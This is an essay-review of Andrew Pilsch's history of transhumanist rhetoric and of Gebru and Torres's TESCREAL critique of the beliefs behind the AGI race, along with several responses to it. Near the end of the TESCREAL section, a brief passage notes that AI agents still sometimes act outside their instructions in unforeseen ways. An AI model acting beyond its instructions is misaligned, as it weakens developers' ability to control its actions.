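# Andrew Pilsch's history of transhumanism and the TESCREAL critique

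## Pilsch's account of transhumanism as a way of arguing about the future

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and finite intelligence. An organised transhumanist movement emerged in the United States and Western Europe from the 1970s, around writers such as Robert Ettinger, who invented cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), and the futurist who called himself FM-2030. The movement has always been small, but its ideas have spread well beyond it, especially among people who work with computers. Scholars disagree sharply about it. From 2023, Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres described transhumanism as part of a bundle of belief systems rooted in eugenics, the project of improving the human stock by controlling who reproduces or which traits are passed on. In *Transhumanism*, the rhetoric scholar Andrew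 Pilsch (2017) had already defended the movement as flawed but worth recovering, because he found in it a way of imagining the future that other radical thought had lost.

Extropianism was the organised, mostly libertarian transhumanism of the late 1980s and 1990s, and Max More was its main philosopher. In 1990 More defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies that seek to carry "the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form" through science and technology. He later listed the relevant technologies, including life extension, nanotechnology, drugs that act on the brain, and "artificial ultraintelligence".

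That last item leads to the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes radical. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, spread the idea in a 1993 essay and expected the event between 2005 and 2030. He reasoned that a mind cleverer than ours could build one cleverer still, and that this process would repeat at increasing speed. Pilsch explains the name by saying that an exponential curve eventually shoots to infinity, which is loose. An exponential curve keeps getting steeper but has a finite value at every date, and a true mathematical singularity needs faster growth. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership in *The Singularity Is Near*. People who expect the Singularity, and often work towards it, are called Singularitarians.

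Pilsch has a degree in computer science and a doctorate in English, and his curriculum vitae lists a 2011 dissertation on transhumanism. His later book on the subject won the 2017 Science Fiction and Technoculture Studies Book Prize, according to *Andrew Pilsch*, his staff profile at Texas A&M University. According to his own website, he has been interim head of the English department there since 2025 and is writing a book on computer bugs, with a chapter on the persistent belief in Silicon Valley that the real world is a computer simulation.

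### Futures made of language

Nobody can observe the future, so Pilsch treats any picture of it as a projection in language, built from some technical knowledge and a good deal of hope. To study such projections, he borrows from John Poulakos, a scholar of the Greek Sophists, the idea that rhetoric works by suggesting what is possible and making an audience want it. He also draws on *The New Rhetoric*, in which Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca argue that the way we phrase a thought changes how real, certain or important its content seems. When the same choices of word, grammar and figure of speech recur across many texts, they form a rhetorical mode, which makes a particular future seem possible and desirable.

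Pilsch calls one such mode evolutionary futurism. Writers who use it describe technology as pushing humans to evolve beyond their present form, and they present this change as near, unavoidable and welcome. By contrast, in the future most people know from *Star Trek*, people like us use new technology without being changed by it.

More's "A Letter to Mother Nature" (1999) is a compact example of this way of arguing. He thanks nature for the human body, complains that she seems to have lost interest in our evolution some 100,000 years ago, and announces that "we have reached our childhood's end". He then proposes amendments to the human constitution, including an end to ageing and a "metabrain" to supplement the cortex. The childhood metaphor implies that anyone who declines the amendments is refusing to grow up.

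A mode is a pattern in language, so a writer can use it without belonging to any movement. Pilsch therefore looks for it in works of modernist poetry, early science fiction, evolutionary biology and French philosophy written long before anyone organised under the name of transhumanism. He hopes to find in them what the later movement threw away.

Pilsch's account of transhumanism is so broad that it risks including everything, though he does set one limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his own history of transhumanist thought, counts Gilgamesh's search for immortality as a precursor. Pilsch objects that people have always wanted longer and better lives, and that the word should apply only where the result is something we would not recognise as ourselves. This test is usable, but Ettinger, one of the founders of transhumanism, barely qualifies. He promised his immortals "soft grass, a fresh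 breeze, fleecy skies" for a thousand years, which is ordinary leisure that lasts much longer. Pilsch has therefore written a history of one line of argument that runs through the movement, and readers who want a history of the movement itself will find it patchy.

### From automata to the body as information

The method is clearest in the case of John von Neumann, the mathematician whose 1945 report on the EDVAC computer helped establish the design that most computers still follow. Von Neumann died before the transhumanist movement began. Late in life he worked on automata theory, a general account of complex biological and computational processes. He proposed that such a process consists of partly independent elementary units, so one can study first how each unit works and then how the units combine into a functioning whole. The second step mattered in practice because vacuum tubes were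 very unreliable. According to his editor, Arthur Burks, von Neumann wanted to organise them so that the computer would be more reliable than its parts.

If organisation is what counts, a brain and a computer can be described in the same terms. Pilsch traces this idea through other writers. The journalist Mark Ward summed up von Neumann's view as the claim that life is a process, not a property. A saying popularly attributed to von Neumann adds that this process can be abstracted away from any particular medium. In a 1987 manifesto for artificial life, Christopher Langton moved from the word "machine" to "algorithm", by which he meant the logic of an automaton regardless of what it is made of. If life is an algorithm, then the body is information, which people can edit or move to better hardware. In line with this reasoning, Kurzweil and the computer scientist Hans Moravec predicted that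 humans would upload their minds into machines.

This is a convincing history of how transhumanists came by one of their main premises. It is weaker as evidence that von Neumann argued in the evolutionary futurist mode. The decisive step, from shared organisation to a life that can change its medium, rests on a journalist's summary and a saying of uncertain origin. Burks reports that von Neumann wanted to build intelligent machines out of poor components. Pilsch also says that von Neumann's new picture of cognition suggested a coming evolutionary leap for humans, but he quotes nothing from von Neumann to support this.

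### Extropia and Utopia

Transhumanists tend to dislike the word "utopian". In a 2011 volume of exchanges with academic critics, Martine Rothblatt replied that transhumanists were no more utopian or naive than the nineteenth-century campaigners for railways, public health and universal education. Max More objected on philosophical grounds that a utopia is perfect and therefore static. He had coined the word "extropia" for the alternative, perpetual progress towards a goal that always stays ahead.

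Pilsch accepts this description but draws the opposite conclusion. He distinguishes utopia, the blueprint or daydream of a perfect place, from capitalized Utopia, a concept he takes from the Marxist critic Fredric Jameson. For Jameson, Utopia is a continuing practice of imagining alternatives to capitalism. People never reach the imagined place and do not need to, since its use lies in the political change they attempt because they want it. So More's goal is Utopian in Jameson's sense because, as More says, it recedes for ever.

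The other half of Pilsch's argument is that utopian thought can no longer work by redesigning the state, as older schemes did, because the welfare state has failed. He also follows the Italian Marxist Franco Berardi and the critic Jeffrey Nealon, who hold that capitalism now works chiefly on people's minds and sells them versions of themselves. If power operates on the self, then imagining a different kind of self is a political act, and the human body takes the place the state once had in utopian thought.

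Pilsch even finds this in Jameson. Writing about the bewildering lobby of the Bonaventure Hotel in Los Angeles, Jameson called the new architecture "something like an imperative to grow new organs". Nealon and Wendy Hui Kyong Chun read such phrases as metaphors for a new political awareness. Pilsch asks what would follow if Jameson meant them literally.

The two goals are alike in that both keep receding, but the similarity is slight, because a company's growth target keeps receding too. Jameson's Utopia is political because it aims at an order beyond capitalism, and nothing Pilsch quotes from More suggests that aim. More also describes progress in familiar terms, such as longer life and greater intelligence, whereas Jameson worried that even our boldest inventions are the present in disguise. Pilsch answers that capitalism depends on a certain kind of human subject, so a being that keeps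 overcoming itself would undermine capitalism. Perhaps so, but a person who never stops upgrading might also keep buying upgrades, which would support capitalism. The argument seems strongest as a proposal that extropian language could serve Utopian ends if someone used it that way.

### The charges of humanism and religion

Many academics would not have thought the proposal worth pursuing. Cary Wolfe is a theorist of posthumanism, which rejects the idea of the human as a sovereign, rational being set apart from animals and matter. He called transhumanism "an intensification of humanism". In his view, it inherits Renaissance and Enlightenment ideals of perfectibility, reason and agency, and repeats the old wish to escape the body.

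Pilsch replies that More wants to change what a human being can be, and that a body remade by technology would force us to rethink humanist values as well. This answers only part of Wolfe's objection, which is to the values that drive the change. Someone can discard the human form and still believe in reason and mastery, as More did when he called humanism "a major step in the right direction" and asked for a rational philosophy to guide the next step. Bostrom also claims that the movement has Enlightenment roots.

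Pilsch gives a better reply at the end of the book, where he more or less grants that transhumanism inherits humanism and defends that inheritance. He argues that the idea of the human underlies many ethical traditions, and that giving it up is risky while politics and economics are dehumanising people. In his view, posthumanist theory has rejected that idea without offering a goal. This is a serious defence of humanism, but it does not show that transhumanism is free of it.

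The other charge is that transhumanism is a faith. The science fiction writer Charles Stross called the Singularity "the Rapture of the Nerds". In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that since the Middle Ages people in the West have treated technical progress as a way to recover a lost human perfection. He traced this idea through nuclear weapons, space travel, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering.

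Pilsch answers that transhumanism changes this religion in two respects. It moves technology inside the body, which makes immortality a literal design goal rather than a metaphor. It also aims at what the philosopher Nicholas Agar calls radical enhancement, far beyond anything we can imagine ourselves doing. Agar says a spectator can identify with the sprinter Usain Bolt, but not with the comic-book hero the Flash, who runs fast enough to travel in time. Pilsch adds that the believers in Noble's account carry out God's plan, while transhumanists mean to become gods themselves.

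This reply fails as a rebuttal. Genetic engineering, which is on Noble's own list, already works inside the body. More importantly, a movement that promises literal immortality is closer to religion than one that offers a figure of speech for it. The reply does show that transhumanism is new. That may be all Pilsch wants, since he calls transhumanism a mutation of Noble's religion and later criticizes transhumanists for being embarrassed by their mystics.

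### Quizzes and supplements

Pilsch's own criticism of the movement is different. Transhumanists struggle to be credible because they seem unserious when they speak mystically and deluded when they speak soberly about living forever. Many have responded by leaving out the strangest claims, and Pilsch calls the result "domesticated" evolutionary futurism. It keeps the gadgets but drops the new philosophy and social order that were supposed to come with them.

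FM-2030's *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) contains more than two hundred pages of lifestyle-magazine quizzes, with titles such as "How Fluid Are You?", and treats buying the right devices as a sign of evolving. Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman wrote a self-help guide to staying alive until life-extension technology arrives, and founded a company, Ray and Terry's Longevity Products, to sell supplements such as green tea extract and melatonin. On its website, the company urged customers to "reprogram your outdated system". Pilsch says that in both cases transhumanism has become a brand people buy in order to be a certain kind of person, which is the economy of the self that a Utopian movement ought to resist.

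Pilsch also criticizes FM-2030's earlier books. In 1973, FM-2030 predicted electronic credit, multinational companies, and people who would rent things and own little, and he expected all of this to bring leisure and abundance. He was largely wrong about the effects of these technologies, though he largely predicted the technologies themselves correctly.

These examples are damaging, perhaps more than Pilsch allows, because the consumer version seems to have been there from the start. The quizzes appeared a year before More's 1990 definition, and their author was one of the founders. Ettinger's endless holiday dates from 1972. The word "domesticated" therefore seems misleading, since it suggests that something wild came first and cautious followers tamed it.

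### Pain, art and politics

Pilsch looks for the wilder version in the past. His first chapter begins with Nietzsche, whom he credits with the idea that the human is a limit to overcome, and moves to two of Nietzsche's readers. The poet Mina Loy had been close to the Italian Futurists, whose hero was a man in a fast car. In her poem "Parturition" (1914), the pain of childbirth widens the speaker's awareness until she feels at one with a cat giving birth and with the flies on a carcass. P. D. Ouspensky, a mathematician turned mystic, warned that evolution can lead to decline as well as progress, so people must experiment on their own consciousness to advance at all. Loy and Ouspensky both put changing the mind before changing our equipment, and Pilsch wants to revive that priority.

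The concept becomes somewhat loose as a result. Evolutionary futurism was supposed to mean that technology drives the evolution. Loy's "Parturition" contains almost no technology, although machines and "unnatural selection" appear in her later *Songs to Joannes*. In Ouspensky, magic takes technology's place.

The book's best argument follows a chapter on the supermen of 1940s science fiction and is about whether evolution beyond the human should be blissful. David Pearce, a utilitarian philosopher who co-founded a leading transhumanist organisation with Bostrom, says it should. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* he predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will abolish suffering over the next thousand years or so. He does not want people to end up like the laboratory rat that stimulates its own brain for days. "Gradients of well-being" would do the job that pain does now, so people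 would still prefer some things to others and act accordingly. As a first step, parents might choose among variants of SCN9A, a gene that affects sensitivity to pain.

Pilsch contrasts Pearce's view with a dialogue by the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, in which one speaker argues that thinking begins in the discomfort of not yet understanding something. On this view, a machine without that discomfort would have no reason to start thinking. Pilsch says that this complicates Pearce's programme without refuting it, which seems right. Pearce could answer that puzzlement would survive as a lower degree of well-being, and that a mind might work just as hard to escape it.

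Pilsch bases his case for suffering mainly on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and palaeontologist. Teilhard believed that aircraft, cables and radio were drawing human minds together into a layer of thought around the earth, the noosphere, which would culminate in a future union he called Omega. Everyone would have to enter it together. Those who went ahead could expect no privileges, and Teilhard compared them to a fragment of steel that flies off a blade at the first blow. Pilsch contrasts this with the self-centred transhumanism he finds in Pearce and in Kurzweil's Singularity. The contrast is an effective criticism of an elite that plans to pay for its own immortality. But Teilhard's image also implies that individuals should accept being used up for the good of the whole, which Pilsch passes over rather quickly.

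Pilsch returns to Kurzweil in the chapter on art. Kurzweil calculates that the roughly 10²⁵ atoms in a kilogram of stone, which are in constant motion, could perform 10⁴² operations per second if properly organised. For now, he says, the rock does no useful work beyond serving as a paperweight or a decoration. Pilsch objects that Kurzweil has quietly replaced "activity" with "computation" and "use" with "use for humans", and has lost the capacity for awe. He prefers the artists Arakawa and Gins, who designed houses with tilting, uneven surfaces meant to train the occupants not to die. He also argues, cheerfully, that internet cat pictures are the babble of an infant global mind. His objection to Kurzweil's substitutions is a good one, but the cat pictures are harder to treat as evidence.

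The book closes with two political manifestos. In "#Accelerate" (2013), Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek set out a form of accelerationism, the view that the way out of capitalism is through it. They distinguish speed from acceleration. Capitalism, they argue, delivers slightly better phones ever faster but holds back technologies that could shorten the working day or take people beyond their present bodies. The "Xenofeminist Manifesto" (2015), by the collective Laboria Cuboniks, ends with the slogan "If nature is unjust, change nature!" The collective wants a society in which gender no longer decides who has power, and it treats free access to hormones and open-source medicine as practical steps towards that. Pilsch considers xenofeminism the first fully worked-out political practice of evolutionary futurism. He proposes replacing Kurzweil's motto, "Live long enough to live forever", with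 "live so that the future might live forever".

Both manifestos come from the left, and neither is a product of the transhumanist movement. In his introduction, Pilsch calls transhumanism the only discourse of the day that imagines a future as alien as communism once seemed. In his conclusion, he suggests that contemporary transhumanism imagines little more than a faster version of the existing economy, while the accelerationists and xenofeminists imagine something "truly alien". The two claims are hard to reconcile unless he thought all along that the rhetoric was worth recovering, rather than the movement, which was only one of the groups using it.

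## The TESCREAL critique of the ideologies behind artificial general intelligence

Pilsch studied the language people use to promise a future beyond the human. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, ask who makes such promises, where their beliefs came from and what they have funded. They criticize the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across most tasks. They argue that a set of beliefs with roots in eugenics led a small group of rich and influential people to think humanity should build AGI next.

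Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023, while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for an online magazine, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, a public discussion between the two. By that June, the *Financial Times* and *Business Insider* had used the term, as Torres noted in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. The full paper did not appear until April 2024, in *First Monday*, an online journal of internet research.

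### The other four ideologies

The first four letters of TESCREAL stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism. Modern cosmism is the belief that humans will merge with machines, leave biology behind and spread through the universe, rebuilding it as they go. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel set this out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows the paper section by section.

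Rationalism, with a capital R, is more a community than a doctrine. It formed around LessWrong, a blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to teach people to reason better, mainly by using probability theory and noticing their own biases. Many members concluded that working on AI was the best use of a well-trained mind.

Effective Altruism is a movement that uses evidence and explicit calculation to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. It took shape in Oxford in 2011 around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and at first focused on global poverty.

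Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time or, in a stronger version, the key moral priority. Gebru and Torres mostly have the stronger version in mind, which relies on very large numbers. Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. If we simply multiply lives by probabilities, improving their odds of existing by one part in 10⁴⁰ would be worth 10¹⁸ lives, far more than the eight billion people alive today.

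### Reasons for treating them as one bundle

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) reports that Gebru and Torres say the seven ideologies have four things in common: ancestry and membership, a story about the end of the world, discriminatory attitudes, and influence in the technology industry.

The shared membership is the easiest link to check. Yudkowsky was an active extropian in the 1990s and founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, nine years before LessWrong. Bostrom, also an extropian, went on to co-found the World Transhumanist Association, direct Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and help create longtermism. Another extropian, Mark Plus, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991. Effective Altruism fits less neatly, because it began with a different cause and joined the others only when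 its leaders turned towards the far future.

The story about the end of the world has a hopeful version and a fearful one. David Pearce hopes for "paradise engineering" throughout the universe, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised "unlimited intelligence and energy before the decade is out". But Bostrom called doom the "default outcome" of an AGI whose goals do not match ours. Gebru and Torres consider the hope and the fear parts of the same outlook, since many of the people who warn about AGI still want someone to build a safe one. They also count effective accelerationism, whose followers want AI developed as fast as possible, as a variant of the bundle rather than a rival to it.

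### The line from Galton

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton, who argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that ability is inherited and that judicious marriages over several generations could produce "a highly-gifted race of men". He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Positive eugenics meant encouraging supposedly fit people to have children, and negative eugenics meant preventing the supposedly unfit from doing so. California's forced sterilization programme ran from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used it as a model. Eugenicists also wrote about their project as a utopia. In Galton's novel *The Eugenic College of Kantsaywhere*, people have to pass psychometric tests before they may reproduce.

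The biologist Julian Huxley links eugenics to transhumanism, a word he popularized in 1957. He wrote that by controlling "the mechanisms of heredity" the human species could transcend itself, and he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The second wave of eugenics came around the 1990s, once genetic engineering seemed able to improve people within a single generation. Its supporters leave the decision to individuals, not the state, and say they have nothing to do with the bigotry of the first wave. Gebru and Torres doubt that claim and call the TESCREAL bundle the prime example of second-wave eugenics.

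To show that one ideology descends from another, critics need evidence that the later writers knew or read the earlier ones and took something from them. For Huxley the evidence is about as good as it could be, since he held both eugenic and transhumanist views and connected them himself. The evidence linking him to later transhumanists is weaker. Globaia's timeline of the argument goes from Huxley's essay to the founding of the Extropy Institute in 1988 and omits Robert Ettinger and FM-2030, who were promoting transhumanist ideas in between. Someone would have to show that they or Max More took their ideas from Huxley or from other eugenicists. The connection to Effective Altruism is even less direct, and depends more on people who influenced the movement later than on the ideas it started with.

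Even a complete line of descent would be weak evidence of what anyone believes today. Galton also devised the statistical measure of correlation, and economists can use it without sharing his views on breeding.

### What believers think now

Gebru and Torres therefore need their separate claim about the present. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, states that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI".

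Globaia collects the paper's evidence. In 1996 leading extropians ranked races by intelligence on the movement's mailing list, while other members worried that the press would call them "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi". In 2002 Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children than clever ones, among threats to humanity's future. Leading figures in the Rationalist community have cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, with approval. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described PELTIV ("Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value"), a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested on people. Candidates lost points for an IQ of 100 and could earn them only for an IQ above 120. People who worked on AI scored highest, and those who worked on poverty or climate change scored low.

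The scoring system seems the strongest evidence, because an institution tried it out and it ranked people by IQ, the eugenicists' favourite measure, though it was used to score their usefulness to a movement rather than their fitness to have children. The other examples show that some prominent people held such views and that their colleagues tolerated them, though two of these examples are more than twenty years old. This evidence doesn't show how common the attitudes are. Finding out would require a survey that put the same questions to members and to a comparable group, such as other programmers and academics, who may be just as impressed by IQ.

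Some of the dispute is about what "eugenics" means. If it includes any deliberate choice about which traits are passed on, then Pearce's suggestion that parents choose among variants of a pain gene is eugenics, whatever his attitudes. But that definition also covers acts very unlike forced sterilization, which was cruel because the state coerced people it despised. It also excludes uploaded minds and AGI, which don't involve heredity. To count AGI as eugenics, Gebru and Torres have to treat the wish to create a superior being as the essence of eugenics, which is more an interpretation than a finding.

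### Founders and funders

Their account of the companies' history is better supported. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited the first book on artificial general intelligence in 2007, using a term that the researcher Shane Legg had suggested. Goertzel's stated aim was "transhuman AGI". In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The founders approached the billionaire Peter Thiel at his mansion after the Singularity Summit conference. Thiel invested, as did Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds Rationalist causes.

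OpenAI followed in 2015, with $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Thiel, Altman and others. Open Philanthropy, the main Effective Altruist funder, later gave it $30 million. In 2021 former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, which raised $704 million within a year. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies provided $500 million of that. He was then the best-known effective altruist who had got rich in order to give money away, and was later convicted of fraud.

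This is good evidence that believers helped start the race, but weaker evidence about why it continues. Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 was about fourteen times what Anthropic had raised in its first year, and the hope of profit is enough to explain it. Some of the links are also weak. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, although the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a separate organisation whose director advises xAI. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI hold none of these beliefs. They claim that the ideologies set the goal, which seems right for DeepMind at least.

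### Harms, and a remedy

The paper's engineering argument does not depend on this history. Engineers test a machine by comparing what it does with what it is supposed to do, but nobody agrees on what an AGI is supposed to do. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while the entrepreneur Peter Voss requires only the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person. In the abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres conclude that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They give the example of Galactica, a model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarize papers, solve mathematical problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism.

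Systems meant to do everything also need enormous amounts of energy and data. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. Workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters. Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, lost potential investors who believed that OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, even though the large models performed poorly in those languages. Gebru and Torres add that companies escape blame for such harms by talking about their products as if they were minds and presenting themselves as guardians against a future catastrophe.

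These harms are real, but it is harder to show that the ideology caused them. Badly paid outsourced work is also common in industries with no connection to belief in the Singularity. Meta, which released Galactica, does not appear in Globaia's account of how believers founded and funded the AGI companies. If a company outside that account released the clearest example of an untestable system, commercial competition may be enough to explain the harms.

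Gebru and Torres propose building "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead of trying to build a system for everything. Lesan's translation software seems to fit that description. One can accept their advice without accepting any of their claims about eugenics.

In 2024, Gebru and Torres could call past attempts at AGI largely unsuccessful and deny that the race to build it was a scientific or engineering project at all. That part of the paper has aged badly, because by late 2026 a single model can write software, prove new mathematical theorems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The case for separate tools is also weaker when one model does the work of many. The argument about testing has held up better, because AI agents still sometimes act outside their instructions in ways their developers did not foresee. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google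 DeepMind paper, concedes part of the difficulty when it says of severe risks that "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild" before deciding what to do. "Cannot be tested" is too strong, because developers can still test a general model for particular uses and dangers, though such tests cover only the situations that someone thought to try.

### Does the label explain anything?

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan partly agrees with Gebru and Torres, despite the title. Yudkowsky wants AI research halted indefinitely because he expects AGI to wipe out humanity, while Andreessen thinks any delay will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not special, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in liberal democracy would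 be obvious to a medieval peasant. A term for these shared assumptions helps outsiders understand the disagreement.

Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, though an effective altruist can worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Torres has since denied this in a published list of questions and answers, writing that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare do not count as TESCREALists. That is a fair answer, but it makes membership depend on what someone thinks about AGI and the posthuman future, so the seven beliefs in the acronym no longer define the group. And if the same assumptions lead Yudkowsky to demand a halt and Andreessen to demand more speed, they explain why both men think AGI matters so much, but not why anyone is racing to build it.

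Brennan also doubts that the beliefs are dangerous. Torres had asked what could be "off the table" for people who think they are protecting paradise. Brennan replies that moral philosophers routinely discuss repugnant thought experiments, and that effective altruists rarely act on theirs. The careers charity 80,000 Hours advises against harmful jobs, and Open Philanthropy divides its money between present and future people. Bankman-Fried's fraud is the difficult case for this argument, and Brennan answers that the whole movement condemned it.

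Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it, whatever their philosophy. This depends on the size of the risk. If the chance is one in ten, concern for the eight billion people now alive is reason enough to act. If it is one in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives, and only the trillions of people not yet born could make it a priority. Brennan says that hardly anyone in these movements thinks the odds are that low. If Brennan is right, longtermism matters less to their choices than Torres supposes.

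The article ends by criticising Torres, who has called for slowing or halting technological innovation and for an end to economic growth. Brennan points out that premature babies and many disabled people would die without technology. This is a strong reply to Torres's wider politics, but it does not address the proposal to build AI for defined tasks. Brennan also does not address the eugenics claim, which is the main claim of the *First Monday* paper.

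James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, made a different objection, from the left, in their 2023 reply "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They returned to the subject in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), a podcast episode on what is wrong with the acronym, the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it. The episode also discussed why it is wrong to worry about future transhumanism when we need to deal with the technologies of today. Gebru and Torres make a similar criticism of people who worry about a future AI apocalypse.

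If there can be a socialist futurism, then people can want to change the human body without sharing the politics of Thiel or Musk. The xenofeminists Pilsch admired are a good example. This counts against treating transhumanism as a billionaires' creed, but not against the claim that it descends from eugenics, because eugenics also had socialist supporters, including H. G. Wells. "Conspiracy theory" seems too harsh for an argument that relies largely on published writings and reported investments. The label is more apt where the only evidence offered for influence is a single shared adviser, as with xAI.

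### From eugenics to extinction

In 2025 Torres wrote more about extinction. An April article listed by Truthdig discusses a "new-age religion" in Silicon Valley that regards humanity as a transitional species. In October, Torres accused Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of using concern about AI safety to hide a "radical transhumanist agenda" in their new book. By November, Jacobin (2025) had presented Torres's view that many technology leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans, and that this desire helps explain their obsession with AGI.

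Torres calls this pro-extinctionism. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres says that believers in the TESCREAL ideologies are as set on eliminating *Homo sapiens* as the efilists, who think that sentient life should end because it involves suffering. Believers would reply that they fear extinction more than almost anyone. Both can be right, because extinction can mean that everyone dies or that the members of a species gradually become something else. The second is roughly what Pilsch saw as the promise of transhumanism. Whether it is sinister depends largely on whether people choose it and whether those who refuse can carry on as they are. Calling Yudkowsky a pro-extinctionist obscures the fact that he wants to prevent an AI from killing everyone. The charge is stronger against people who do not much mind whether humans survive alongside their successors.

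*TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, revises this account of the movement's origins. It dates the movement to the early 1990s and traces it to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as twentieth-century eugenics. The Russian Cosmists hoped to raise the dead and settle other planets, which is closer to the dream of filling the universe with posthumans than anything in Galton's work. Including Cosmism makes the history more accurate, but it leaves less of that history for eugenics to explain.

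## Other critics of longtermism and the Singularity, and their use of Pilsch

Four years before Gebru and Torres coined their acronym, Raimondi (2019) raised a serious objection to Pilsch's proposal, that nobody could say how to carry it out. *An all-too-human future?* reviews Pilsch's book in *Contemporary Political Theory* with two others that also try to save something from the idea of the human. Of the other two, one draws on Caribbean, African and Islamic thought, and one returns to socialist humanism.

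Raimondi credits Pilsch with showing how varied transhumanist thought is, when most people know only the dream of copying a mind into a computer. For a political theorist, the most interesting part is Pilsch's new account of utopia as a project to change the body instead of the state.

Raimondi's first complaint is that accelerationism would expand capitalism without challenging the conditions that sustain it. This overlooks the distinction that Williams and Srnicek draw between speed and acceleration, since they think capitalism holds the important technologies back. But Raimondi also borrows an argument from the book on socialist humanism, that a picture of the future is worthless unless someone can say which forces would make it real. Raimondi uses it against both Pilsch and the book's own editors, who share his hopes for accelerationism. Pilsch's best answer is xenofeminism, which names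 practical steps, though it is less clear how those steps would together lead out of capitalism.

The second complaint concerns Pilsch's wish for humanity to master itself collectively. Raimondi objects that self-mastery depends on a habit of reflection that belongs to individuals. Many of Pilsch's own examples support the objection. Loy's speaker gives birth alone, and Ouspensky experiments on his own consciousness. Only Teilhard insists that everyone transform together.

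Another reviewer liked the book much more, and recommended it as a guide to understanding and criticizing belief in the Singularity. This reviewer suggested that, with communism discredited and consumer capitalism heating the planet, the Singularity may be the only popular vision of the future that still competes with ecological collapse. It could even be Silicon Valley's true ideology, more so than the free-market beliefs people usually attribute to it. The reviewer thought that belief in the Singularity came close to fascism and rested on a eugenic idea of merit, and hoped Pilsch could help turn it into something better. So at least one reader saw no conflict between Gebru and Torres's charge and Pilsch's hope of rescue. The suggestion about Silicon Valley is hard to test, though, because the billionaires who talk about the end of work and death also make their money in ordinary ways.

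### Transhumanism as humanitarian aid

By the late 1990s, the extropians' libertarian politics had become an embarrassment to transhumanists who wanted universities and governments to take them seriously. Gleiberman (2023), in the University of Antwerp working paper *Effective Altruism*, describes how Bostrom, Pearce and Hughes responded by setting up new organisations. In 2002 Hughes advised the movement to reject its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and to support government action to make the new technologies safe and share them fairly.

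Gleiberman uses the term "transhumanitarianism" for the presentation of transhumanist goals as a humanitarian mission. Some transhumanists promised to save lives. In 2002 the Singularity Institute asked potential donors, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" Aubrey de Grey, who wants to cure ageing, pointed out that more than 100,000 people die every day of causes that almost never kill the young. He argued that research on ageing would therefore add more years of healthy life than feeding the starving. Other transhumanists made the more sober promise to protect future generations from dangerous technologies.

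In Gleiberman's account, Effective Altruism brought this case to a much wider public. Newcomers learn that they can save lives cheaply by paying for bed nets or deworming pills for poor people far away. Those who stay longer learn that most people who will ever live have not been born yet, so the people who most need help are far away in time. They also learn that the way to help these people is to work on AI and engineered pandemics. Gleiberman concludes that the movement is a "Trojan horse for transhumanism".

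Gleiberman borrows the idea of inoculation from the media scholar Vincent Mosco to explain why people would promote a technology by warning that it could kill everyone. By admitting the dangers early, they leave their critics less to attack and become the obvious experts to put in charge of those dangers.

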